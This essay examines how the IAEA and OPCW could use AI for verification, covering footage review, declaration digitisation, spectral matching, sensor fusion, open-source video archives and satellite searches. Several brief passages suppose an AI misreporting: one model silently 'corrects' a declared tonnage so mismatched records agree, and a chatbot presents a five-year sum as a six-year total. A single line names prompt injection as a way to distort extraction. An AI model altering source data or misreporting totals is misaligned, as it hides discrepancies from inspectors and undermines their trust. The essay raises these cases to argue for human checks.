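Events that never appeared in training are harder to detect. A yes-or-no classifier must assign every picture to one of two classes, and it can confidently put an unfamiliar object in the wrong one, so its scores may show nothing unusual. One answer is to keep a second method that misses different things. Simple motion detection raises many false alarms, but it responds to any change in the picture, including objects that nobody thought to label. The IAEA's 2021 cask study also mentions early experiments with a model meant to flag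 unexpected behaviour in general. The IAEA describes the JRC's trainer as complementary to its own detector, and running both lets reviewers check events that only one of them flags.

Explanations from the software are a weaker check than they appear, because they can highlight the expected features even when the classification is wrong. In one project that Anderson and colleagues describe, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used image models to classify spectrograms, pictures of how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Specialists expected a good model to concentrate on vertical stripes. One model's explanations sometimes showed that pattern for spectrograms it had labelled "curtains".

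### Sampling what the tool discarded

Once a tool is in use, someone has to check a sample of the images it discarded to learn what it missed, as the particle-detector inspectors do.

Random sampling gives less assurance than one might expect. Suppose a tool reduces 700 events to 11, and a reviewer checks a random tenth of the 689 discarded events, 69 of them, and finds nothing relevant. By the 3/n rule, up to about 4% (3/69) of the discarded events could still be relevant, which is 30 events. If all 11 flagged events were relevant, the tool could have missed almost three-quarters of the total. Checking 300 discarded events and finding nothing lowers the limit to about 7 events, still a miss rate of nearly 40%. At a minute each, those 300 checks take five hours, close to half of the time the tool saved.

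These are worst cases that the sample doesn't rule out, and a tool that has done well on known events is unlikely to perform nearly that badly. But they show that a clean sample of discards can't replace a test on known events, because the sample puts an upper limit on the share of discarded events that are relevant, while inspectors want to know the share of relevant events that the tool discarded. When relevant events are rare, the tool can discard a large share of them even if they make up a tiny share of the discards.

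Reviewers can use their time better by choosing where to look. Discarded images that scored just below the threshold deserve more checks than those far below it, as do days when the operator reported a movement and the weeks after a change in the room. It also helps to have a second person review one randomly chosen week in full, without seeing the tool's results, because this covers kinds of events that no one thought of when training the model.

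A small random sample is still worth reviewing because it can reveal problems with the cameras. A few discarded images from each camera every week will almost never include a missed cask transfer, but a reviewer will see immediately if a camera is pointing at a wall.

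## Processing state declarations and confidential records

Staff can check camera footage against an operator's reported movements only if they can find the reported figures. Often the figures are on paper, in a scan or in a file format that the inspectorate's database can't read, and someone has to convert them first.

Roughly 90 states submit declarations to the OPCW, in any of six official languages, according to the OPCW working group's report. The declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the states send non-standard formats, including printed and handwritten pages, and staff type in that data by hand. The archives also hold undigitised paper files and old scans of poor quality.

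Staff need the data to check whether a declaration is internally consistent, whether it fits the state's earlier declarations, and whether the transfers it reports are accurate. Carolyn Browne, the organisation's director of verification, described these checks to the working group in April 2025 (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2025). The transfer check often reveals that an exporter and an importer have given different figures. A typing error can create or hide such a discrepancy.

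### From paper to database

In March 2026 the working group proposed an AI-assisted workflow, drawing on the IAEA's experience:

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Digitise | Turns old and new declarations into machine-readable text and keeps the originals | Confirms that the text matches the page |
| Translate | Produces an English version | Checks it, with professional command of both languages |
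| Extract | Puts the relevant data into fixed fields | Corrects any field that differs from the original |
| Approve | Holds the record until someone signs it off | Approves it once it accurately represents the declaration |
| Store | Keeps the record in a searchable database and logs every step | Searches, compares and analyses |

To meet the group's accountability principle, the log is meant to show when a declaration arrived, when and how staff digitised it, who validated the result, who approved the extracted data and who has opened the record since.

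The search is meant to match meaning as well as exact words, so that a query finds an entry however the state phrased it. This also makes confidential records much easier to consult, including for people who shouldn't see them. Someone who once had to request a paper file could now compare 20 states in a minute, so every search result has to be subject to the same access limits as the files. The group also expects the database to produce statistics, such as the total quantity of certain chemicals traded in a year, without revealing what individual states produce. But if only two states export a chemical, each can subtract its own figure from the published total and learn the other's.

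### The "as-declared" rule

The working group's principle of document fidelity adopts the IAEA's "as-declared" rule, under which software leaves the state's text unchanged, including typing errors, inconsistencies and ambiguities. An invented example shows what information would be lost if the software corrected them.

State A declares that it exported 48.5 tonnes of a controlled chemical to State B last year. State B declares that it imported 4.85 tonnes from State A. The gap is 43.65 tonnes, and the matching digits suggest that someone in State B misplaced a decimal point.

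A language model that tries to be helpful might record State B's figure as 48.5. The two declarations would then agree, so the comparison would raise no flag and the reviewer would have little reason to open the original page. But the discrepancy may not come from a misplaced decimal point. Most of the cargo may have left State A in December and arrived in January, in which case it should appear in State B's next declaration. A trader may have redirected it to a third country. State A may have reported the wrong figure, or 43.65 tonnes may be missing. Changing the figure removes the only reason anyone would have to find out which of these happened. It also leaves the OPCW with a figure that State B could truthfully deny declaring.

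Under the rule, a reviewer first opens State B's declaration. If the declared figure is 48.5 and the software misread it, the reviewer corrects the record, which must match the declaration. If the declared figure is 4.85, the record stays at 4.85 and staff ask both states about the difference. If State B replies that it made a mistake and sends an amended declaration, the database should keep both versions. A single error means little, but the same error three years in a row for the same chemical would deserve a closer look.

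The model can still point out that the decimal point looks wrong, as long as it does so in a separate note. It is also safer for the model to read each declaration without seeing the trading partner's figures, because a model that has already seen 48.5 is more likely to read a smudged 4.85 as 48.5.

Accurate reading also matters for the OPCW's relations with its members. Suppose states declare 4,000 transfers in a year, each reported by both sides, and the software misreads 1% of the 8,000 figures. That would produce about 80 false mismatches, which staff could rule out in under two days at ten minutes each. If staff queried governments without checking first, the OPCW would be asking them to explain its software's mistakes.

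Comparing transfers also gives some information about completeness. Browne told the group that almost a third of member states had no national law to enforce their obligations under the convention, which led to significant underreporting. If State A declares an export and State B doesn't declare the import, the comparison exposes the omission, but it can't detect a chemical that State B makes and uses at home.

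Some mismatches will remain even when every figure is copied correctly, because states disagree about which chemicals and facilities they have to declare. The OPCW has explored a pilot to reduce discrepancies in transfer reports with a blockchain, a shared record that participants can add to but can't secretly alter. The blockchain could stop either side from changing an entry later, but not from entering a wrong figure.

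### The IAEA's document tools

Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA described the agency's tools to the working group in September 2025. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), an extraction tool helps staff enter reports that may arrive on paper, and a person verifies the result. The IAEA was developing a similar tool for the complex site maps that states submit in many formats, and had promising results from models that handle both text and images. Its developers trained these models on artificial examples, which avoids some of the difficulty of collecting confidential maps for training, but a model that does well on artificial maps still needs testing on real ones.

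The IAEA's offline chatbot, ChatSG, translates, summarises and retrieves information for safeguards staff. Schneeweiss saw AI's potential in doing easy tasks more efficiently rather than in exceeding human abilities. According to an account of the talk, human checks ensure high accuracy, but the account gives no error rate for the extraction tool or ChatSG.

The document system attaches a confidence score to help staff identify discrepancies that need investigating. Reviewers can also use such a score to decide which entries to check most closely. If a declaration has 2,000 pages with ten entries on each, software that reads 99.5% of entries correctly will misread 100 of the 20,000. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each entry needs almost 28 hours to check them all, but less than an hour and a half to check the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

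If those 1,000 entries contain 80 of the errors, the remaining 20 are in entries the software got wrong with high confidence. Staff can test the scores by checking whether entries scored at 99% are right about 99 times in 100. But even accurate scores don't justify approving the other 19,000 entries without review.

### Chemical names, skipped rows and invented answers

The working group singles out chemical names as especially hard to translate, because languages and naming conventions describe the same compound differently. Acetone, for example, is also called propanone and dimethyl ketone. Similar names can refer to different substances, as with methanol and methanal. The Russian word *benzin* means petrol, while benzene is *benzol*. A fluent translator who doesn't know chemistry could miss a wrong name that looks plausible, so a chemist should check the names too. The group notes that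 subject experts are better placed to spot scientifically implausible output.

Where a state gives registry numbers, they can help catch software misreadings. Chemical Abstracts Service assigns each substance a number whose last digit is a check on the others. The check multiplies the digits before the last one by 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the right, and adds the results. For water, 7732-18-5, the sum is 8×1 + 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×4 + 7×5 + 7×6 = 105, which ends in 5 and so matches the last digit. If the software misreads the 8 as a 3, the sum is 100 and the number fails. The test catches most misread digits, though not all. If the page itself contains the faulty number, the as-declared rule applies and staff record it with a flag.

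The group advises setting an error rate that triggers a systematic review. For extraction errors in general, staff could recheck 400 entries from each batch and review the whole batch if they find five or more errors. If the software's true error rate is 0.5%, this rule would trigger an unnecessary review about one time in 20. If the true rate is 2%, the batch would still pass about one time in ten. A larger sample would reduce both risks.

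Under a single error threshold, a misspelt street name counts as much as a misplaced decimal point. Quantities, chemical identities and trading partners need stricter limits than addresses. Because the sample contains only entries that the software extracted, staff have to look for skipped rows by comparing page counts, row counts and column totals with the original.

People who question a chatbot instead of reading the records risk getting invented answers. *RADIANT-LLM* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieval to reduce them in nuclear engineering. Retrieval helps with questions about what one document contains, but totals are harder. If an analyst asks for State B's imports over six years and nobody has digitised the third year, a chatbot may add up five years and present the sum as the six-year total. It is safer for the software to run an ordinary database query and show the rows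 it used, so that the analyst can see that a year is missing.

Like the text search of camera footage, search by meaning returns only the closest matches, so a poor result doesn't prove that a state never declared something. To check that, staff need an exact search of the approved fields and need to know which declarations are still on paper.

### What an air gap protects and what it costs

Both inspectorates keep confidential data on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. This mainly prevents staff from accidentally sending a state's declaration to a company that might store it, and attackers from reaching the data over the internet. In the five months before March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warns that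 a successful campaign of this kind could take full control of the organisation's information systems or reach confidential information. Vetted access to a commercial model wouldn't remove the risk of a company storing a declaration, because the declaration would still go to the provider's servers.

An air gap does little against staff who abuse legitimate access or against harmful files that someone carries in. The working group also lists prompt injection, in which text in the input acts as an instruction to the model. Injected text can't send data out from an isolated machine, but it could still distort an extraction, so checking the record against the original page matters on a closed network too.

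An inspectorate that works offline gives up some model quality because it can install only models whose files it can obtain, mostly open-weight ones. Staff must bring in each update by hand, check its security and repeat the reference tests, so the installed model tends to fall behind. This probably matters little for printed tables in a familiar layout, but is likely to matter more for handwriting, poor scans and mixed languages. The OPCW could measure the difference by writing mock declarations, which contain no secrets, and running them through both its own model and the best online ones.

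Slow updates also have an advantage, because a model that stays the same keeps the error rate staff measured, whereas a provider can change an online model at any time. The experts at the IAEA workshop pointed out that retraining a model to add specialised knowledge takes considerable resources and has to be repeated regularly. Letting the model retrieve passages from a document collection avoids much of this, since staff can add new documents without changing the model.

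Staff are probably the larger cost. The UN's trade and development body built its own language-model tool for searching documents. *Free to play* (2024), its account of the project, lists flexibility, lower costs and in-house knowledge as benefits. The drawbacks it lists are the time and skills required and a less polished, less powerful product. The OPCW working group calls for data scientists, data engineers and software engineers, plus five to ten subject experts with advanced training in overseeing AI.

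The OPCW will find this hard to pay for. Late payments by member states forced it to draw €3 million from its reserve fund in 2025. The OPCW also limits how long staff may stay, so it would regularly lose the people who know how the system works. The group therefore wants written procedures and a record of why developers chose a particular model.

### Public documents can go to outside companies

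The IAEA has made a very different arrangement for material that isn't secret. Its agreement with Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, lets the company use IAEA data to refine its AI models and develop tools for searching nuclear information. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the partnership aims to make the IAEA's unclassified information, including its publications, easier to use. Atomic Canyon had already trained a search platform on millions of pages from the US nuclear regulator.

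An outside company can hold the text of public documents, and readers anywhere can report mistakes. Errors in processing them also do less harm. The IAEA uses a tool called NADIA to help assign subjects and index terms in its database of published nuclear literature. Bales (2025) describes this as formerly slow expert work with a vocabulary of more than 31,000 terms. If NADIA files a paper under the wrong heading, a researcher may overlook it, whereas a tool that misreads a state's declaration may lead the IAEA to put an unfounded question to a government.

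The two kinds of work can still benefit each other, because a model trained on public nuclear texts can be installed on a closed network without any confidential data leaving it. Atomic Canyon and Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced an open-source model for the nuclear sector in 2024, and an inspectorate could in principle run such a model on its own machines.

### The proposed OPCW pilot

There is no public sign that the OPCW has begun the pilot the working group proposed. On 10 March 2026 the OPCW's director-general told member states that the scientific advisory board still had to formally adopt the report, and that he then had to endorse it. At the same session the European Union (2026) welcomed the organisation's work on AI, and India (2026) took note of the recommendations, but neither committed to paying for a system. Slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif in *Temporary Working Group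 on Artificial Intelligence* still present the declarations system as a recommendation.

Later activity has centred on training and cooperation. In September 2026 China hosted a four-day workshop on AI in chemical safety and security (People's Daily Online, *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods*, 2026). The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists 25 OPCW documents and press releases from 14 September to 2 November 2026, and none of the titles mentions a declarations pilot. This is weak evidence that there was no pilot, since the list covers only seven weeks and a small trial on confidential records might not be made public. An earlier AI "pilot" announced by the OPCW (2025) was a training project for member states.

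The OPCW already uses AI on public material, through a platform introduced in 2025 that scans scientific publications, patents and news for relevant technology. It also has a large new set of confidential records. In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 boxes of documents, containing more than 50,000 pages. OPCW staff have scanned them and its experts are analysing them, though the director-general's statement doesn't mention using AI for this. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 1,700 hours to read them once, roughly a working year. Software that sorts the pages by subject and date could help experts decide what to read first. A sorting mistake would do less harm than an error in the declarations database, as long as someone eventually reads the remaining pages.

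## Identifying chemicals and checking chemical weapons allegations

Establishing what was in a container or in the soil around it takes a laboratory, because documents show only what a state wrote down. The teams that collected papers in Syria therefore also took 19 samples at the 20 locations they visited in the year to March 2026, as the OPCW told its member states that month. Inspectors need samples both to check declarations and to investigate alleged chemical weapons use, and in either case a government that dislikes the result will look for a reason to reject it.

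### How a sample becomes evidence

A critic can claim that someone swapped the sample, that it was contaminated, or that the laboratory misread it. Chain of custody, a continuous record of who has held the sample since collection, addresses the first claim. Inspectors seal and number each container, and everyone who receives it signs for it and checks the seal. A gap in the record weakens the sample as evidence, however good the chemistry is, because no later test can show where the container was during the gap.

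Designated laboratories deal with the other two. These are mostly national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples without knowing what is in them. The OPCW sends portions of a field sample to at least two of them, together with control samples. If a laboratory reports a toxic chemical in a control that contains none, something went wrong at that laboratory.

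To identify a substance, the laboratories use an instrument to measure a pattern called a spectrum. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules apart and records the masses of the pieces. Software compares the spectrum with a library of spectra from known substances, and a chemist looks for agreement between at least two different techniques.

One positive sample may leave questions open. At one Syrian location, a sample from August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. Inspectors went back in January 2026 and took four more samples to clarify the finding.

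Custody also can't begin until inspectors reach the evidence. That same month, an OPCW team went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 cylinders that might have counted as undeclared chemical weapons. The OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities not to move them, but they were gone when the team arrived. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where the team found parts that may have come from them. Syria promised to investigate, but no analytical software can determine what inspectors would have found by sampling the missing cylinders.

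### Matching instrument readings

Library matching works well for known industrial chemicals in controlled conditions. According to the OPCW working group's 2026 report on AI, library matching is less certain with complex mixtures and new threats, which investigators of an alleged attack may face. Field samples often contain breakdown products, ordinary pollution and unknown substances together. A library also covers only a fraction of existing molecules, and the search finds nothing useful if the substance isn't in it.

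AI can help identify chemicals in two ways. A forward model predicts a molecule's spectrum from its structure, which lets analysts add unmeasured substances to the spectral library. An inverse model starts from a measured spectrum and proposes structures that could have produced it. One group reports good accuracy for both.

The group hopes that predicted spectra will expand reference libraries from thousands of known compounds to millions of hypothetical ones, but a bigger library also produces more accidental matches. If a wrong compound has a 1 in 100,000 chance of fitting a measured spectrum well enough to count as a match, searching a library of 20,000 entries would give 0.2 wrong matches on average, and searching 10 million would give 100. If a second, unrelated technique rules out 99 of those 100, about one wrong candidate remains, along with the right one if the library contains it.

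A match with a predicted spectrum is a lead that a laboratory would normally confirm by comparing the sample with a real reference standard, but a new substance may not have one. The group accepts that any AI-assisted method has to meet the strict criteria the OPCW already applies to verification work, and that designated laboratories should help validate the models against reference standards. It also warns that general-purpose image classifiers are poorly suited to spectra, because a model has to handle instrument-specific noise and overlapping signals.

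### Combining sensors

Inspectors in the field carry detectors that give quick but sometimes wrong results. Sensor fusion combines readings from several detectors. Software can do this at three levels, by merging the raw signals, merging features extracted from each signal, or identifying the chemical separately from each detector's readings and then combining the results.

The gain from combining detectors depends on their failing for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each recognise a toxic chemical 95% of the time and raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases. If their errors are independent and inspectors act only when both sound, false alarms fall from 1 in 100 harmless cases to 1 in 10,000. But detection also falls from 95% to about 90%, so inspectors miss nearly twice as many toxic chemicals.

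Bayesian fusion updates the probability of contamination with each detector reading instead of applying a fixed rule. If 1 in 1,000 of the places that inspectors check is contaminated, the probability of contamination is about 9% after one alarm and about 90% after two independent alarms. If one detector sounds and the other stays silent, it is about 0.5%. EU-SENSE, a European Union research project, used this kind of reasoning to combine readings from fixed and mobile sensors into one estimate of the threat.

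The same arithmetic greatly overstates confidence if the errors aren't independent. If the same dust sets off both detectors, the second alarm adds almost no evidence. The group mentions a commercial analyser in which each of two techniques narrows the other's search. That should reduce mismatches, but it also means that agreement between the two is no longer independent confirmation, and a report shouldn't count it as such.

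Much of the group's evidence for fusion comes from other fields. One system it cites told fire from harmless vapour without a mistake in tests, and another improved lung cancer detection. Neither result is much evidence of how a fused detector would perform at a bombed site. A more modest benefit is that a drone carrying several sensors could warn inspectors of danger before they walk in. The drone may miss something, so they should still wear protective equipment when it detects nothing.

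### Tracing where a chemical came from

Identifying a substance doesn't establish who made it. Investigators use chemical forensics to look for characteristic traces that suggest two samples, such as one from an attack site and one from a stockpile, have a common origin. The OPCW set up a separate working group on chemical forensics, which held its fifth meeting in Helsinki in June 2025 (OPCW (2025)) and finished its mandate at the end of that year.

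Software can compare hundreds of small features in two samples more consistently than a person can. But, like the classifiers for camera footage, it may attribute an unfamiliar sample to one of the sources it was trained on unless its developers let it answer "none of these". Even a sound match can't show who released the chemical. It may show that two samples came from the same batch, or only that two producers worked in a similar way, and the difference matters a great deal to an accused government.

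### Four small research projects

In July 2024 the OPCW launched an AI Research Challenge, funded by the European Union and the United Kingdom. Its terms offered four teams up to €65,000 each for a year's work, which would pay for roughly one junior researcher per team. *Enhance OPCW’s ability to detect and respond* (2025), a repost of the organisation's announcement, lists the winners.

| Team | Purpose of the project |
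|---|---|
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, United Kingdom | Find distinctive chemical signatures in mass spectrometry data, to compare samples of chemical warfare agents |
| TNO, the Netherlands' applied research organisation | Identify listed chemicals automatically and extract forensic information that helps trace their origin |
| University of Alberta, Canada | Predict new toxic compounds, to build a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents |
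| Korea Military Academy, South Korea | Assemble hazard data on a class of toxic compounds, for chemical analysis and for planning field missions |

The teams were due to submit an interim report after six months and a final report at the end of 2025. The projects were still running in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025). In its March 2026 report, the working group expected "a wealth of information" from them but gave no results. There is therefore no published accuracy figure for any of the four, and their funding would cover a feasibility study at best.

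The British project looks the easiest to test, since a laboratory can prepare pairs of samples with a known common origin, mix them with unrelated ones and count how often the software is right. The Canadian project is harder to judge because the compounds it predicts may never have existed. It also raises more of a secrecy question than the other three projects.

The call for proposals also suggested using open-source data to corroborate reports of chemical weapons use. None of the four winning projects does this. Independent groups have done most of that work.

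### Videos of alleged attacks

Syrians filmed much of their war and posted the footage online, where platforms often deleted it for showing violence. The Syrian Archive, which activists founded in 2014, copies such videos before they disappear. It records where each one came from and stores a digital fingerprint, a short code that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. These records establish a chain of custody, but only from the time the archive makes its copy. The group's database on chemical weapons holds more than 800 verified videos of about 200 reported attacks.

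The archive's parent organisation, Mnemonic, keeps similar collections for other wars. By 2020 its Yemen collection held about 5.9 billion video frames. One person would have needed some 2,750 days to watch it all without stopping, or nearly 40 years at normal working hours. Mnemonic estimated that software could search it in about a month.

The software came from VFRAME, a project that the artist and researcher Adam Harvey started to help human rights groups search conflict footage. VFRAME trains image models to recognise particular munitions. Real pictures of a given munition are scarce, so the project makes its own training images by rendering 3D models in artificial scenes and photographing 3D-printed replicas in realistic surroundings. Its early work was on cluster munitions, which are easier to recognise than many chemical weapons because factories make them to a standard shape.

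As in the satellite search, even a very low rate of false alarms means a lot of checking. A model that wrongly flags one frame in 10,000 would flag 590,000 of the 5.9 billion frames. Grouping neighbouring frames into clips reduces the checking considerably, since a reviewer can dismiss a whole scene at once. Developers have to test the model on real footage, such as a shaky, dark video of a half-buried fragment, to learn its miss rate.

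A detection shows only that part of an image resembles the object the model was trained on. An analyst still has to find out what the object is, and where and when someone filmed it. People repost old footage with new captions, and the same clip can appear under several titles, which makes one piece of evidence look like several. Someone may also have staged or forged the scene. Even if the object is real and correctly identified, its presence in a street doesn't show who fired it.

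Images of chemical weapons are also limited as evidence because a camera can't see what a munition contained. In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the control of a Syrian air force unit had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder in an attack at Kafr Zeita, Syria, on 1 October 2016. They concluded that 35 people had been injured and dozens more affected. Pressurised cylinders are also ordinary industrial goods, so a detector trained to find them would flag workshops, hospitals and scrapyards. Even a correct detection would be weak evidence of a chemical attack without information about the victims, the crater and the flight.

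The investigation behind that finding ran from March 2024 to December 2025. Such investigations combine interviews, site visits, documents and analysis, and the OPCW has asked Syria for military logs and flight records relevant to other incidents. Archive footage can help fix a time and place or contradict a witness, and AI can find footage that nobody had thought to look for. This helps most when investigators arrive years after the event and may find little left to sample.

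Open-source findings can also matter before an investigation starts. The OPCW says it can't act on the allegations from Sudan's civil war on its own initiative, and as of March 2026 it had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more. Well-documented footage could help a government make such a request, although a government that doesn't want an investigation can ignore it.

### The dilemma of recommendation 14

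In its fourteenth recommendation, the working group says the OPCW should explore AI tools that anticipate unknown chemical threats. The tools would predict which chemicals outside the current lists might serve as weapons, where controls on making them have gaps, and how they would appear in instrument readings. Though meant for defense, such tools would produce knowledge that the convention exists to contain. The group's report cites a case in which scientists showed that a drug-discovery model could be misused to propose toxic compounds.

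The argument for doing it is that a laboratory with no reference data for a substance may be unable to say what harmed the victims until long after the attack. The lists of controlled chemicals gained four entries in 2020, and the group notes that the OPCW has trouble choosing the right protective and detection equipment for these because so little public information about them exists. The convention also covers chemicals that are not on its lists, so inspectors need to recognise those too. After five European governments concluded in February 2026 that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned, the OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, however it was made.

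Supporters can add that refusing wouldn't keep the knowledge from others. Anyone can use some of the relevant software without an identity check, so the OPCW might be the only party to refrain.

I don't think this last argument carries as much weight as it seems to.

A public model's raw output is a long list of guesses, most of them wrong. A list that leading specialists had checked and ranked would be far more useful to a weapons programme, because the programme would have much less sorting to do.

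A leak would also be permanent. The OPCW is a regular target of cyberattacks, and because it limits staff tenure, people who had worked on the list would keep leaving. In September 2025 members of the working group thought that making and handling toxic chemicals still took substantial human expertise, which limits what a thief could do with a list. But the final report predicts that automated laboratories will spread and need less of that expertise, so a list that is fairly safe today may be more dangerous in ten years.

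The recommendation combines outputs that differ in value and danger. Predicted instrument signatures would help every laboratory that receives an unknown sample. Predictions about how someone might get around controls would help only the few people who propose changes to the lists. Any proposal to add a chemical also goes to all member states, so acting on these predictions would reveal part of them. The case for producing signatures is therefore much stronger than the case for the rest.

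As models get better at inferring chemical structures from spectra, publishing a compound's spectral signature comes closer to publishing its structure. A signature library would therefore need protection too.

Recommendation 14 doesn't specify who would hold the outputs, who could query them or what must stay unpublished. In the September 2025 discussions, the subgroup on prediction noted that the same capabilities could help someone evade detection or design new toxic agents, and called for a governance framework with transparency and auditability (OPCW). For companies that sell chemical design software, the final report lists user identity checks, filters that block dangerous requests, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. The OPCW could reasonably adopt the same measures, and its situation requires some stricter ones.

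The main choice is whether the OPCW alone holds the library of outputs or the designated laboratories hold it too. Most of those laboratories belong to governments, so sharing the library with them would also give it to their governments. It would be safer to keep a single copy on an isolated system at the OPCW. A laboratory with an unidentified spectrum would send it in and get back a short list of candidates. This is slower, and it requires laboratories to trust a library they can't inspect.

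The OPCW could require each query to carry the number of a registered sample, so that nobody can browse the library. Someone outside the team would review the query log, since a long series of queries could reveal much of what the library contains. One candidate for reviewer is the OPCW's AI adviser, a post whose creation Germany has welcomed (Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*).

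The predicted compounds, any ways of making them and any ranking by danger should never be published. Member states will still want to know what the OPCW is doing in their name, and under the working group's transparency principle, they should know. It could tell them that the library exists, how well it performs on known substances, how many queries it has answered and what auditors found.

The same questions apply to the Canadian project, which was meant to produce a library of predicted toxic compounds by the end of 2025. The public call included risk mitigation in its selection criteria, and applicants were asked to consider legal and ethical issues. The call had no rule on who may keep the library afterwards, though the full contract terms, which applicants had to request, may include one.

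The OPCW can test whether predicted spectra help identify chemicals before it predicts any for dangerous ones. It could take a few hundred well-studied industrial chemicals, remove their measured spectra from the library, and see how often analysts identify them correctly using predicted spectra alone. If analysts rarely succeed, there is no reason to predict spectra for dangerous chemicals. A high success rate would show roughly how much the OPCW could gain, although accuracy on common chemicals may overstate accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Testing first fits the subgroup's order of work, which put the evaluation of AI tools for reading spectra in the short term and predictive models of unknown threats in the long term.

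## Searching satellite images and other open sources for nuclear sites

Finding a nuclear site that a state has never declared is much harder than analyzing a sample from a known building. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the IAEA has no comprehensive process for reliably finding undeclared facilities, and tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable. Independent analysts don't receive those tips, so they start with something public, such as a photograph or a news clip, and try to work out the location it shows.

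### From a television clip to 320 silos

For decades China had only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, and elsewhere learned that this was changing. Hans Kristensen of FAS came across a short clip of a military exercise on Chinese state television. Kristensen compared features in the clip with commercial satellite images and located the exercise in a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres that analysts hadn't previously identified. Workers there were building silos, the underground launch tubes for missiles, beneath inflatable domes like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter.

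The domes gave analysts a shape to look for. The *Washington Post* reported on 30 June 2021 that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research institute in California, had identified about 119 silos under construction near Yumen. On 26 July, FAS announced another 110 near Hami. On 12 August, a US Air Force research institute disclosed a third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*. Korda puts the total for the three fields at 320, more than double the number of silos Russia operates.

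*A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age* (Krawec 2025), written for new analysts, divides this kind of work into four steps: establish the context, acquire images, analyse them and draw conclusions. The silo researchers had spent years building up context by following Chinese state media, so they could recognise the significance of a few seconds of television.

To save money on images, analysts use a method called tipping and cueing. They look for a large change, such as new construction, in free, low-resolution images, then buy a high-resolution image of only that spot. When analysing the image, they allow for the season, time of day and camera angle, which all alter how a building looks.

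Krawec's example of a Chinese reactor that produces more plutonium than it consumes shows why context also matters when drawing conclusions. Many power stations give off visible steam when they are running, but this reactor is cooled by liquid sodium, so a cooling tower without steam doesn't mean it is off. An analyst who didn't know this would misread the image, and so might a model trained mostly on pictures of water-cooled plants.

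Soon after the silo finding, the Chinese state-owned tabloid *Global Times* reported that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News coverage at the time. A wind farm under construction is also a set of evenly spaced building sites in open country, so software that looked only for that pattern would flag both wind farms and silo fields.

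Kristensen and Korda (2021) answered with their analysis of the images and with apparent confirmations from US officials. Those officials could judge the sites using the government's own satellites rather than the think tanks' pictures, but they may have had a motive to stress a Chinese threat, as *Global Times* pointed out. The match with the domes at the training area is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on trusting any government.

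The images showed much more about China's construction work than about its arsenal. A silo may be empty, and a missile may carry one warhead or several, so analysts cannot work out the number of warheads by counting silos.

### An estimate that came within 13 warheads

Analysts seldom learn whether their estimates are right. An exception came in 2010, when Hans Kristensen and Robert S. Norris estimated from public sources that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads. As they were about to publish, the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113. They made the estimate without AI. Kristensen combines budget documents, treaty data, records released under freedom of information law, and satellite images.

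An error of 13 warheads, about a quarter of one percent, is strong evidence that patient counting can work for a country that publishes a great deal. It is weaker evidence that estimates of Chinese or North Korean forces are accurate, because analysts have far fewer documents on them. A total can also be right because mistakes cancel, for example if analysts count too many warheads of one type and too few of another.

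The same documents would make a good exercise for a language model, but its answer wouldn't show whether it can count, because any current model's training data probably includes the declassified number.

### Searching wide areas for a known shape

The television clip saved a great deal of searching. *Detection via Persistence* (Smartt, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a project of Sandia National Laboratories and the satellite company BlackSky, estimates that a skilled analyst may be able to search only 100 to 250 square kilometres of images a day. At that speed, one person could cover the Chinese training area in four to ten working days, but would need between 150 and 380 years to cover all of China, about 9.6 million square kilometres.

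AI's clearest contribution is searching satellite images at a large scale. Once analysts know that a certain kind of dome matters, a model can look for it everywhere. But the model needs examples to learn from, and the world has few nuclear sites of any one kind. Research groups have tried several ways to work around this shortage.

One approach is to look for something more common than a nuclear site. Han, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, trained a model to identify buildings and other artificial structures. They combined a public dataset with images of well-known nuclear complexes, then tested the model on images of nuclear facilities from several sources. They scored it by pixel and by whole object, because a model can label most of a large building correctly and still miss several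 small ones. They report in the abstract that it extracted most structures of interest, with some false positives, but give no rates there. The model could save an analyst hours of tracing buildings at a known complex, but this task doesn't test whether it can tell a nuclear complex from a cement works.

The Sandia team chose to track vehicles because public datasets contain very large numbers of labelled cars and trucks, so a model can learn to count them and a person can then interpret the pattern. *Detection via Persistence*, by Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues, describes the project's first trial, in which the team ordered 33 images of an industrial building site over two weeks in 2018 and received 26. By following buses and cars through the day, analysts could see where workers arrived and left. The full collection, including older images, had fewer than 50 images but contained thousands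 of changes, and the analysts examined only a fraction of them. The trial covered one site, and the analysts already knew its purpose.

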